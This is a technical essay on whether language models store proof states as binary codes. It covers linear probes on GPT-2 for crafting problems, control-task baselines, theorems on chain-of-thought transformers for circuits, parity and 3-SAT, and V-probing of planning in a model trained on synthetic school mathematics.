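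For the probes, Xue and colleagues made restricted versions of the dataset with 32, 64, 128 or 256 craftable items, each of which counts as one proposition. They fitted one linear probe for each of GPT-2's 12 layers in each version, 48 in total. Each probe takes the layer's 768 numbers at the last token, after the chain of thought has ended, and returns one score per item. A positive score means the probe predicts that the item is in the final proof state.

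They fitted the probes by logistic regression, using 1,024 prompts for the 32-item version and 2,048 for the others, and tested each on 256 other prompts. A perfect fit to the 1,024 training prompts would not have been evidence that GPT-2 encodes the proof states, since 768 weights can usually fit that many random labels.

On the test prompts, probes did better at deeper layers and worse with larger sets of items. The effect of depth makes sense because the last token is the same in every finished answer, so before the first layer its vector depends only on the length of the text. Any information about wool or sticks that a probe finds in that token's vector must have come through attention, and each layer can add more of it.

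### Whole states and F1 scores

Xue and colleagues scored the probes in two ways. Accuracy, as for the one-layer models, requires all n items to be right, which gets much harder as n grows. At 99% per bit with independent errors, the share of fully correct states is 0.99^n:

| Propositions | Whole states correct at 99% per bit | Per-bit accuracy needed for 90% of whole states |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 72% | 99.67% |
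| 64 | 53% | 99.84% |
| 128 | 28% | 99.92% |
| 256 | 8% | 99.96% |

Real errors probably aren't independent, because a probe that misses string may well miss the fishing rod too. Errors that cluster in the same prompts leave more prompts fully correct. Still, accuracy on whole states would fall steeply with n even if the model encoded every item equally well.

Per-bit accuracy would reward a probe that always answers "no" when most items are unavailable. The F1 score avoids this by ignoring correct "no" answers:

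F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of available items that the probe finds, FP is the number of unavailable items it marks as available, and FN is the number of available items it misses. A probe that always predicts "no" has an F1 of 0. If 10 of 256 items are available, a probe that finds 8 of them and wrongly marks two others has an F1 of 0.8, although 98% of its bits are correct. Xue and colleagues added up these counts over all items and prompts before computing F1, so common items affect the score more than rare ones.

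F1 also fell as the number of items grew, which could happen even if GPT-2 encodes large sets just as cleanly as small ones. With 10 items available, a probe that finds 95% of them and raises a false alarm for 1% of the rest would have an F1 of 0.95 if there are 64 items in all and 0.87 if there are 256, because there are more chances for false alarms. Rare items are also harder for the probe to learn. If 10 items are available in a typical prompt, each item is available in about 80 of the 2,048 prompts used to fit the probe when there are 256 items, compared with 320 when there are 64.

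### Separable, but not shown to be two-valued

Xue and colleagues take the probes as evidence that propositions are linearly separable in GPT-2's hidden states, and they say this grounds their binary theory. The claim about separability is reasonable, and the probes could have failed, as they would on the base-4 code from the 1999 network.

They go further and suggest that the parts of the embedding space relevant to reasoning may be well approximated by binary vectors, citing the probes as support. The probes can't show this, because both metrics use only the sign of each score, which is binary by design.

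GPT-2 could store graded values instead of binary ones, like the counts inside the one-layer construction, perhaps with a higher value for an item that appears in more sentences. Xue and colleagues have published their code, so adding a histogram of the raw scores would take little work.

### The final state is already in the text

A more serious problem is that GPT-2 has already written the answer by the time its hidden state is probed. Xue and colleagues check whether the model treats an item as craftable by searching its output for "so I can create" followed by the item's name. If a text search can recover the derived items, a probe might be detecting much the same text through the hidden state.

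Their sample prompt and its correct answer show how little logic this would take. The table counts how often each item appears:

| Item | In the prompt | In the answer | Total | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Log | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Wool | 2 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| String | 2 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| Stick | 2 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| Fishing rod | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Brick | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
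| Stone stairs | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

Every available item appears at least twice and every unavailable one appears once. Even if the last hidden state were only a sum of the word vectors in the text, a linear probe with a threshold between one and two could recover the whole proof state. This rule would fail on other prompts, such as those where an item the player can't make appears in two recipes. Counting only the words in the answer would avoid that error, and attention can easily favour recent text.

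*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows the general problem by testing probes on representations that lack the feature in question but contain another that correlates with it. The probes still scored above chance, and their accuracy rose with the correlation. In the crafting problems, deriving an item and writing its name are almost perfectly correlated whenever GPT-2 answers correctly.

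A probe can decode a proposition from a hidden state even if the model didn't deduce it. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) aims to extract logical propositions from a model's activations. One example is decoding WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." That is a reasonable goal for a monitoring tool, but the text already states the fact. Likewise, the sentence "I have Wool, and so I can create String" in GPT-2's context already states that string is available.

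Another difficulty is that Xue and colleagues probed only the final state, whereas a proof state should change as the derivation proceeds, with the bit for "string" off at first and on later. At the last token, GPT-2 has just written that it can't create anything else. A list of items is no longer useful at that point, so even a clean bit vector there might be left over from earlier steps. Researchers have since probed planning step by step in a model trained on synthetic school mathematics.

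When Xue and colleagues misled the model, the probes tended to recover the wrong state. This is consistent with the probes reading either the model's conclusions or the misleading words.

### Control tasks

Researchers have several ways to check what a probe's accuracy means. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, train the same kind of probe on a second task whose labels are random. They do this because a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information.

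Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb, to each word. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it everywhere. If "dog" draws tag 17, then every "dog" in the data has tag 17. Grammar is no help, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between real and control accuracy the probe's selectivity. On hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, two kinds of probe looked equally good until they made this comparison:

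| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

This supports the choice of linear probes for GPT-2. But even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so a linear probe can itself learn a good deal from word identity.

The control also changed which layer looked best. Accuracy on the real tags was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy advantage may come from easier access to word identity. The trend in GPT-2 could have a similar explanation, since deeper layers may contain more information about the item names without representing the proof state any better.

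Their control doesn't transfer directly to the crafting problems, because each prompt supplies one hidden state and the last token is always the same. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a simpler version, shuffling the labels ten times and averaging the results. But on new prompts, a probe trained on shuffled proof states will do no better than guessing from how common each item is. This control therefore measures chance performance and can't detect whether a probe has memorized words.

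*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* offers a more useful model. Its probes predict which hidden states will recover the answer when patched into another run. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. In the crafting problems, length is a similar shortcut, since longer answers derive more items. Shuffling proof states only among answers with the same number of sentences would show how much of the probes' success came from length.

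A closer counterpart to the random tags would be to label each prompt with the items that its starting items would yield under invented, random recipes that GPT-2 has never seen. The model can't have derived those items, so any accuracy a probe reached would come from other information in the hidden state, such as which starting items the prompt named, and from the mapping the probe itself learned.

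A high control score can be hard to interpret, however. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It would have been the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but another test in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the information in a random labelling. With an invented recipe book, the label for some item may be equivalent to "the player started with a sheep", which GPT-2 may well store. A high score would then reflect information GPT-2 stores about the text rather than the probe's power, but it would still make accuracy on real proof states weak evidence of deduction.

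### Untrained models and other baselines

Another check is to fit the same probes to a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Its attention spreads fairly evenly over the earlier tokens, so its last hidden state contains a blurred mixture of all the words. If probes on this mixture did nearly as well as probes on the fine-tuned model, the original result would be weak evidence of what GPT-2 had learned. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022), which probed GPT-2 and two other models for grammatical gender and number, used both randomised models and random vectors as baselines. One researcher describes a variant for LLaMA-2-13B in the discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, an online post about probes that find combinations of unrelated facts. The variant shuffles the trained weights within each parameter, which keeps their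 values but scrambles what the model has learned.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews other baselines, including always guessing the most common label and probing static word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every context. For the crafting problems, probing the sum of these vectors over the whole text would test the word-count explanation directly. Probing the original GPT-2, before fine-tuning, on the same finished answers would show how much of the probes' accuracy depends on the model having learned to craft.

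Belinkov also describes control datasets, in which the probed property is irrelevant to the model's task. For example, a crafting prompt could list items belonging to a second player who never takes part. If probes recovered that player's items as well as the first player's, the last hidden state would look like a general record of the text.

Xue and colleagues report none of these controls for their GPT-2 probes, though the probes were a small part of a paper about something else.

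### How to separate a stored state from remembered words

The existing data allow a partial test. The fine-tuned models were right on more than 85% of their test prompts. If that figure refers to whole answers, each test set may contain up to about 2,450 wrong ones, in which the written text disagrees with the correct proof state. Suppose GPT-2 leaves out the sentence about string although the player can make it. If a probe still indicated that the player can make string, that result would be hard to explain as a stored copy of the answer. A negative result would be less informative, because it could reflect either the written text or a failure to derive string.

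A more decisive experiment would keep the words the same and change what follows from them. The recipes could have numbers, and GPT-2 could learn to write which recipe it uses instead of naming the product. Two prompts might then be:

- Recipe 1 makes string from wool. Recipe 2 makes stone stairs from a brick. The player has wool.
- Recipe 1 makes stone stairs from wool. Recipe 2 makes string from a brick. The player has wool.

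In both cases, the correct answer is that the player can use only recipe 1. The prompts contain the same words the same number of times, but string is available only in the first and stone stairs only in the second. A probe that relied on word counts would give the same reading for string in both and be right half the time. A probe that scored well above 50% would show that GPT-2 had connected the recipe it used with the item that recipe makes. A probe on an untrained GPT-2 should score close to 50%, and if it didn't, it would be getting the answer from word order.

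The probe should be trained on some pairs and tested on others that contain new combinations of items, so that it can't rely on memorised recipes. Numbering the recipes at random would prevent it from using "recipe 1" as a clue to any one item.

Success on these pairs wouldn't show whether the code is two-valued, which requires the histogram, or whether the model uses the code. To test use, the experimenter would have to patch the reading for string before the last token, where Xue and colleagues probed, while GPT-2 still has to write the step for a recipe that needs string. Patching at the last token couldn't change any later step, because GPT-2 has none left to write.

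## Parity, circuits and satisfiability: proofs that written steps can carry the bits

GPT-2's written answer already contained the final proof state, so the probes could not distinguish a stored state from remembered text. In principle, a transformer does not need the stored state. Several theorems describe transformers that write one bit of a computation at each generated step and look it up in later steps. In some of these transformers, the hidden states also take only two values, but mostly because the designers fixed the components that produce those values.

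### One token for each gate

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) construct a two-layer transformer that evaluates such a circuit by writing one gate's value per token, with each gate coming after its inputs.

The paper's smallest example has two inputs and two gates. Gate 3 is NOT input 1, and gate 4 is input 2 AND gate 3. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for gate 3 and then 1 for gate 4.

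The wiring diagram sits in the positional encoding. At position 3, the encoding contains the position's own address, the type of the next gate, and the addresses of that gate's two inputs. Attention in the first layer fetches the first input, a, and attention in the second layer fetches the second, b. The last MLP then computes

relu(1 − a − c) + relu(a + b + c − 2)

where c is 1 for AND and 0 for NOT. (OR gates can be built from the other two.) As the model works out gate 4, the first five coordinates of its hidden state fill up like this:

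| Stage | Last token | First input | Second input | Result | Gate type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After attention in layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The other coordinates hold the three addresses, written in −1s and 1s, and a constant. Every coordinate that carries a bit holds exactly one of two values, partly because of rounding. At the lowest precision the proof allows, the largest representable number is 3.75 and the smallest positive one is 0.25. A token at the wrong address scores −3.75, and e^(−3.75) is about 0.02, which rounds to 0. Attention therefore reads only one token, without the leakage that the Horn-rule construction had to control.

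But the hidden state holds only the bits for one gate. For a circuit with 500 inputs and 500 gates, each address needs ten bits, so the hidden state has 36 coordinates. At five bits per coordinate, it can hold 180 bits. That is too few to record even the inputs, so the full state of the computation exists only in the text.

Decoding the most recent gate's value from a hidden state with a probe would tell us little about how a transformer stores states. A written bit enters the model as one of two embedding vectors, so its representation at the bottom layer takes one of two values, apart from positional information. This is true of every transformer, including an untrained one.

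The construction also builds the circuit into the positional encoding, so a different circuit or a longer input needs a different encoding. The Horn-rule transformer instead gets its rules from the prompt.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

Li and colleagues argue that writing steps helps because each written token gives the model another pass through its layers, as in the Horn-rule transformer, so its fixed depth no longer limits the number of serial steps.

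Part of this is proved, and part rests on conjecture. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per number can compute only functions in AC⁰, the class computed by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs. Parity, the function that tests whether a string has an odd number of 1s, is outside AC⁰, so such a transformer must fail to compute it on long enough strings.

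If the precision may grow with the logarithm of the input length, the limit for fixed-point numbers becomes TC⁰, which adds majority gates and includes parity. A harder problem, composing a long list of shuffles of five objects, is outside TC⁰ only if TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, which complexity theorists widely believe but haven't proved. A transformer can solve this problem even at fixed precision if it writes a number of steps proportional to the input length.

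A logarithmic number of steps doesn't help, because log₂ n binary tokens allow only n possible chains, and a circuit could try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives a related result for a graph-connectivity problem. One long chain can succeed, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than chance, again assuming an unproven conjecture.

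Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. On the shuffles, models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five positions. Since a chain of thought also supplies extra training labels, they trained a third group to predict the same intermediate results without seeing them as inputs. On the three tasks that seem to need serial computation, the models with written steps did better than this group, with the largest gains in shallow models, so reading the steps back helped beyond the extra supervision. Only one of those tasks, evaluating random circuits, had true-or-false values in its chain. The shuffles used the digits 1 to 5, and iterated squaring used numbers up to 999, so the benefit doesn't depend on the steps being bits.

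### Parity in one bit at a time

Parity needs very little memory. To find the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, a model can write a running answer:

| Step | Previous answer | Next bit | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (the first bit) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last 1 means that the number of 1s is odd. Each step needs only the last token and one input bit.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, study a version that is hard to learn rather than hard to compute. Only k of the d input bits count, and the model isn't told which. They write the bits as +1 and −1, so that parity becomes a product, and multiply them in pairs. If the five bits above become −1, +1, −1, −1, +1 and the secret positions are 1, 3, 4 and 5, the chain has three steps:

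- x₆ = x₁x₃ = (−1)(−1) = +1
- x₇ = x₄x₅ = (−1)(+1) = −1
- x₈ = x₆x₇ = (+1)(−1) = −1

The transformer has one layer. Attention averages the two numbers to be multiplied, which gives 1 or −1 if they agree and 0 if they differ. A fixed function φ then turns the average into the product, since φ(±1) = 1 and φ(0) = −1.

Training on final answers alone gives almost no guidance about which bits count. With 64 bits of which 32 count, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets, and the parities of any two are uncorrelated over random inputs. A guess with 31 of the 32 positions right does no better than one with none right. Kim and Suzuki prove that gradient methods with slightly inaccurate gradients need more than a certain polynomial number of steps. The theorem assumes worst-case inaccuracy and does not cover methods that compare examples with each other, such as Gaussian elimination, which solves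 the problem easily.

If the training loss includes the intermediate products, one gradient update is enough. In the example, x₆x₁x₃ equals 1 for every input, because x₆ is the product of the other two. With any other pair in place of x₁ and x₃, the product averages near 0. Because of this difference, the gradient update raises the attention weights on only the two correct positions. The result assumes teacher forcing, in which the model sees the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own.

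Without teacher forcing, early mistakes spoil the later steps. Kim and Suzuki prove that the model can still learn in log₂ k updates if a mask lets each level of products read only lower levels, a filter blanks out levels whose inputs the model hasn't learned yet, and every attention weight is rounded to the nearest integer after each update.

The experiments used 64-bit inputs and much smaller learning rates. With 32 secret bits, the model trained on answers alone never improved on a constant output of 0. A model trained on its own chains without the filter reduced its error on the intermediate steps but never got the final answer. The model with teacher forcing and the model with the filter both solved the task without rounding.

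### Moving the parity chain into the layers

At each of these "written" steps, the model passes on a real number close to 1 or −1 instead of picking a token from a vocabulary, so the written step and the activation are the same thing. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* and remove the written steps altogether.

The model uses one layer for each level of the tree of products. Training starts with the whole chain visible, then replaces one level at a time with zeros, starting at the bottom. By the end, the model sees only the input bits and blank positions, and each layer computes the products at its level and writes each one at its own blank position. With 16 secret bits, four layers write eight, four, two and one products.

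The theorem shows that the hidden states approximate the correct products, each 1 or −1, with an error that shrinks exponentially in a small power of the input length. This is the clearest prediction of a two-valued hidden code among these results. However, the products are spread over 15 positions rather than listed in a single hidden state, so a probe of only the last token might find just the final answer.

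Huang and colleagues prove this for sufficiently large inputs. With the smaller training sets the theorem covers, a 30-bit input would get an attention score of 2 on each of the two right positions and 0 on the other 28. Softmax would then give each right position only 17% of the attention, so the average would come mostly from the wrong positions. At that size the experiment is better evidence than the proof. A four-layer model with 30 input bits, 16 of them secret, reached 100% validation accuracy, and its attention maps show each position's attention concentrated on the correct two.

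The attention maps show which positions the model attends to. They don't measure how its activations are distributed, but in this architecture the attention pattern nearly implies the distribution. If attention averages two numbers that are each 1 or −1 and φ acts on the average, the output has to be close to 1 or −1.

### Which assumptions make parity discrete

The rounding acts on the attention weights, not on the states. It removes small unwanted updates, and in the multi-layer proof it also keeps finished layers from changing while later ones train. It isn't needed to produce nearly binary values, since Kim and Suzuki's proof with teacher forcing has no rounding and still gives values that approach ±1 as the input grows.

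The two values come mainly from the training targets and from φ. The targets are exactly 1 and −1, and a fixed readout compares the activation with them directly, so any other pair of levels would count as an error. A trained readout could have rescaled or mixed the activations first. The function φ is also fixed in advance. It is flat at −1, 0 and 1, so it shrinks small errors, as the clamp does in the Horn-rule transformer. For example, −cos(πt) satisfies the conditions for φ. If the average should be 0 but comes out as 0.05, this function returns −0.988 instead of −1, so the error drops from 0.05 to 0.012.

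In both papers, training adjusts only the attention weights. Huang and colleagues also use fixed gates to control which positions each layer writes to. Gradient descent determines which bits the model combines, but not the encoding in which it stores the result.

### Searching for a satisfying assignment

Circuits and parity need no guessing. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, treat a problem that does. In 3-SAT, a formula is a list of clauses, each with at most three literals (variables or their negations) joined by OR. The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. An example with three clauses is

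C₁ = ¬x₁ ∨ x₂, C₂ = ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃, C₃ = ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃

where ¬ means NOT and ∨ means OR. The procedure guesses a literal, then deduces what it can. If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one has to be true. If all of them are false, the procedure goes back and reverses a guess. The table counts the literals in each clause that aren't yet false:

| Current assignment | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ | Next action |
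|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 3 | 2 | guess x₁ |
| x₁ | 1 | 2 | 2 | deduce x₂ from C₁ |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | deduce x₃ from C₂ |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 | conflict in C₃, backtrack |
| ¬x₁ | 2 | 3 | 2 | guess x₂ |
| ¬x₁, x₂ | 2 | 2 | 1 | deduce ¬x₃ from C₃ |
| ¬x₁, x₂, ¬x₃ | 2 | 1 | 1 | every clause is true, so write SAT |

Pan and colleagues built a transformer that writes out this search. It turns each clause and each assignment into a vector with one place for each variable and one for its negation. In the order x₁, x₂, x₃, ¬x₁, ¬x₂, ¬x₃, the clause C₂ is 001110, and the assignment that makes x₁ and x₂ true is 110000. An unassigned variable has 0 in both places, which distinguishes it from a false one.

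A second vector marks the literals that the assignment hasn't made false, here 111001. Its dot product with C₂ is 1, the count in the table. The transformer derives its decisions from such products:

- The formula is satisfied if every clause shares at least one literal with the assignment.
- There is a conflict if some clause has a count of 0.
- For deductions, it adds up the clauses with a count of 1, caps every entry at 1, and removes the variables that already have values.

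For the assignment x₁, x₂, the sum of the three clauses is 011221. Capping each entry at 1 gives 011111, and clearing the bits for the assigned variables x₁ and x₂ leaves 001001. The bits for x₃ and ¬x₃ are both 1 because C₂ requires one of these literals and C₃ requires the other. The model can write only one of them, and the conflict appears at the next step.

An attention head can approximately test all clauses at once for satisfaction or conflict, to any chosen accuracy. Deduction requires an attention head and an MLP. Another flag records whether the assignment still contains a guess, and a priority list determines the next token. For example, if there is a conflict and a guess to reverse, the model outputs the backtrack token.

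The whole construction has seven layers with five attention heads each. At every step, it recomputes the assignment vector by summing the tokens since the last backtrack, so a literal that survives a backtrack has to be written again. The assignment is therefore stored in the text between steps, and the bit vector is a temporary copy. The layers use graded counts as well as two-valued vectors and flags, much like the Horn-rule transformer.

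### Compiling the search and training it

Pan and colleagues also wrote PARAT, a tool that converts a restricted kind of NumPy code (Python code for working with arrays) into transformer weights. They used it to compile a model for formulas with up to 20 variables and 88 clauses, and the model got every formula right in 51 test sets of 2,000. To rule out guessing from the number of clauses, they kept the ratio of clauses to variables near the point where random formulas are about equally likely to be satisfiable or not. One type of test set used pairs of formulas that differed by a single literal, with only one formula in each pair satisfiable.

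In the worst case, the search takes up to p·2^(p+1) tokens for p variables, or about 42 million tokens for 20 variables. In the tests, it took fewer than 8p·2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables.

They then trained ordinary Llama-style models, the smaller with 70 million parameters, on 500,000 formulas with written searches. Some models were trained on formulas with 6–10 variables and others on formulas with 11–15. When tested on formulas with as many variables as in training, the models gave the right verdict at least 99.1% of the time, even if the formulas were sampled by a different method. They transferred much better than BERT did in Zhang and colleagues' study, where it had to answer without writing any steps. The two studies used different logics and models, so the written steps may not account for the whole difference.

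The searches were a little less reliable than the verdicts. Pan and colleagues counted a search as correct only if every token followed the rules, and allowed any legal order of guesses and deductions. Between 86.1% and 99.4% of searches passed. In the worst case, models trained on a skewed set of formulas and tested on the pairs gave 99.8% correct verdicts but only 86.1% correct searches. In at least 13% of those runs, therefore, the model broke a rule but still reached the right verdict.

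Accuracy dropped steeply when the number of variables fell outside the range seen in training. Pan and colleagues had shuffled the variable names in training, so the models had seen all 20, and unfamiliar tokens don't explain the drop. Pan and colleagues connect it to their theory, in which the transformer's size depends on the number of variables, but that can't be the whole explanation at these sizes.

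One set of compiled weights handles problems with 4 to 20 variables, and the 40 bits of an assignment fit within the smaller trained model's 512 coordinates. Suitable weights exist at these sizes, but training on shorter problems didn't produce them.

The reported tests of the trained models score their written verdicts and searches, not their activations, so they don't show whether these models compute anything like the constructed vectors. Probing for the conflict flag would be a poor test, because a conflict usually means that the next token is a backtrack, and the probe could simply be detecting that upcoming token. It would be more useful to probe at the point where the construction has both x₃ and ¬x₃ switched on. Neither literal can be in the text yet, and only one will be written next, so finding both in the hidden state would be evidence of the parallel deduction that Pan and colleagues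 designed.

### Growing weights and saturation

The compiled model works only if its attention is sharp. Pan and colleagues control this with a factor β that brings softmax closer to a hard maximum. At β = 17.5 and above, the model solved all the paired formulas, but below that it made more mistakes as the number of variables grew.

Ordinary training might sharpen attention by itself. In 2021, William Merrill and colleagues argued that a transformer's weights grow during training, which pushes the network towards saturation, where attention goes entirely to the top-scoring positions. If one position outscores another by 1, softmax gives it 2.7 times as much attention. If the query and key weights both triple, the gap grows to 9 and the ratio to about 8,100. In the parity model with 30 input bits, raising the two correct weights from 2 to 10 would increase each correct position's share of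 attention from 17% to 49.97%.

Saturated attention selects positions discretely, but the values it retrieves can still be graded. A saturated head with three tied positions returns their average, which can be a third or two thirds even if each position holds a 0 or a 1. Large positive or negative inputs push a sigmoid's output towards 1 or 0, whereas a ReLU's output grows in proportion to any positive input. Layer normalisation and penalties on large weights can also limit the growth in attention scores that leads to saturation.

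The later parity and 3-SAT results are consistent with the argument about attention, but they come from models that are either hand-built or heavily simplified. They don't show that activations in ordinary language models become two-valued during training.

### Two-valued text and two-valued hidden states

The results make quite different predictions about what a probe should find:

| Result | Written steps | Hidden states |
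|---|---|---|
| Circuits (Li and colleagues) | One bit per gate | Two-valued by design, but only for the current gate |
| Parity with a chain (Kim and Suzuki) | Real numbers near ±1 | The same numbers |
| Parity without a chain (Huang and colleagues) | None | Near ±1, one product per position |
| Compiled 3-SAT model (Pan and colleagues) | Literals, backtracks and a verdict | A near-binary assignment and flags, with graded counts |
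| Trained 3-SAT model (Pan and colleagues) | The same kind of search | No prediction |

Only the parity proofs show that training produces two-valued activations, and they assume two-valued targets and a fixed φ. For a language model that writes its steps as ordinary tokens, the theorems predict at most that the text will be two-valued. Such a model can reread "true" or "false" in its own text whenever it needs to, and compute in between with whatever internal representation training produced. The best place to look for stored bits is therefore in how the model represents facts it has worked out but not yet written.

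## Plans in a model trained on synthetic school mathematics

A model solving a word problem has to choose which quantity to compute first, before it has any written steps to reread. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) used probes to look for the information behind such choices in a small transformer trained on artificial school mathematics. The probes recovered nearly all of this information, including which quantities the solution would need. But each probe gave the model the name of a quantity before reading the hidden state, so the model may have computed the information only after seeing the name.

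### The problems and the model

The dataset, iGSM, imitates GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. A program draws a dependency graph, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second is computed from the first. It then writes one English sentence for each stated quantity, shuffles the sentences, and puts a question before or after them. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, give a small example, which in plainer English goes like this:

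- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- How many organs does each salt marsh have?

The answer requires two quantities that aren't given in the problem. The number of organs in each manatee is the number of its ilea plus the number of its salivary glands, and the number of organs in each marsh is the number of its manatees times the number of organs in each manatee. The problem also doesn't include the fact that glands and ilea are organs, so the model has to learn this from many other problems.

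All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps every result between 0 and 22. The solution computes 18 ilea, 3 + 18 = 21 manatees, 21 glands, 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee and 21 × 16 = 14 organs per marsh. It computes each needed quantity in one sentence, after the quantities it depends on, and leaves out the walruses. Every solution in the training data is minimal in this way.

This example takes five operations. Problems in the medium version of iGSM have up to 20 stated quantities and take up to 15 operations in training and 23 in testing. Problems in the hard version have up to 28 stated quantities and take up to 21 operations in training and 32 in testing. Ye and colleagues also used different solution templates (solutions with the names and numbers removed) for training and testing.

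The model is a 12-layer GPT-2 with 768-dimensional hidden states and rotary position encoding, which marks positions by rotating the query and key vectors. Ye and colleagues trained it from scratch on only these problems. Training on the medium set took 100,000 steps of 512 sequences each, or about 39 billion tokens in total. The model solved 99.1% of problems with 15 operations and 76.8% of those with 23, where a solution counted only if every step was valid. On ordinary test problems, it almost never computed a quantity it didn't need.

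### Six properties of a plan

Ye and colleagues probed for six properties, all of them yes-or-no except the last. Three are the parts of a planning state from the crafting example, applied to quantities: whether each one is needed, known (already computed) or computable next. The other three are:

- Depends on: one quantity depends on another, directly or through others.
- Needed and computable next: the quantity has both of these properties.
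- Value: a number from 0 to 22, or a 24th option for a quantity not yet known.

For the marsh problem, we can put the quantities in the order ilea, manatees, glands, organs per manatee, organs per marsh, walruses. "Needed" is then 111110 from the end of the question onwards. Three of the other properties change after each sentence:

| Quantity just computed | Known | Computable next | Needed and computable next |
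|---|---|---|---|
| none | 000000 | 100001 | 100000 |
| ilea | 100000 | 010001 | 010000 |
| manatees | 110000 | 001001 | 001000 |
| glands | 111000 | 000101 | 000100 |
| organs per manatee | 111100 | 000011 | 000010 |
| organs per marsh | 111110 | 000001 | 000000 |

The number of walruses can be computed from the start but is never needed, so the last two columns differ only in the walrus bit. "Depends on" has one bit for each ordered pair of quantities, and 10 of the 30 bits are on. After the second sentence, the first two values are 18 and 21, and the other four are unknown.

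As in the crafting problems, part of the state is already in the text, which names each known quantity and gives its value. At each step of this problem, only one bit of "needed and computable next" is on, and it identifies the next sentence. A probe for it might just be detecting what the model is about to write. The probe would be more informative in problems where several needed quantities are ready at once, such as Ye and colleagues' own example, which starts with two given numbers, 17 and 13, and has a solution that can begin with either.

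"Needed" and "depends on" are better tests of whether the model holds a state it hasn't written down. No sentence lists the needed quantities, and the probe is applied at the end of the question, before the model has written any of the solution.

### Naming the quantity to the probe

The probes for the crafting problems had a separate output for each item. That isn't practical for iGSM, which has around 100,000 possible quantity names, only a few of which appear in any one problem. Ye and colleagues instead cut the text off at the point of interest and append the name of a quantity, in words, between two markers. The frozen model processes the resulting text, and a linear classifier reads the last layer's hidden state at the second marker. To test whether one quantity depends on another, they append both names. They call the method V-probing, for "variable".

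The model was not trained on these markers, so the probe also has to adjust the input embeddings. It replaces the embedding matrix E with E + UV, where U has 8 columns and V has 8 rows, and trains U and V along with the classifier. If the vocabulary is GPT-2's usual 50,257 tokens, the adjustment has 408,200 trainable parameters, while an ordinary linear probe for one yes-or-no property would have 769. On the medium set, each probe trained on 25.6 million examples.

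The adjustment also applies to the words of the problem. The hidden states that the classifier reads differ from those the model has when it solves the problem normally, because the text has an extra name at the end and the embeddings of all the words may have shifted slightly.

### What the probes recovered

For "needed", the probes had these accuracies on the medium set, in per cent:

| Position of the question | 15 operations | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
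|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 99.8 | 98.7 | 97.9 | 96.9 | 94.7 |
| First | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Last, re-asked | 93.4 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| First, re-asked | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 98.2 |

A re-asked problem keeps the original sentences but asks about a randomly chosen quantity. The operation counts in the table are for the original problem.

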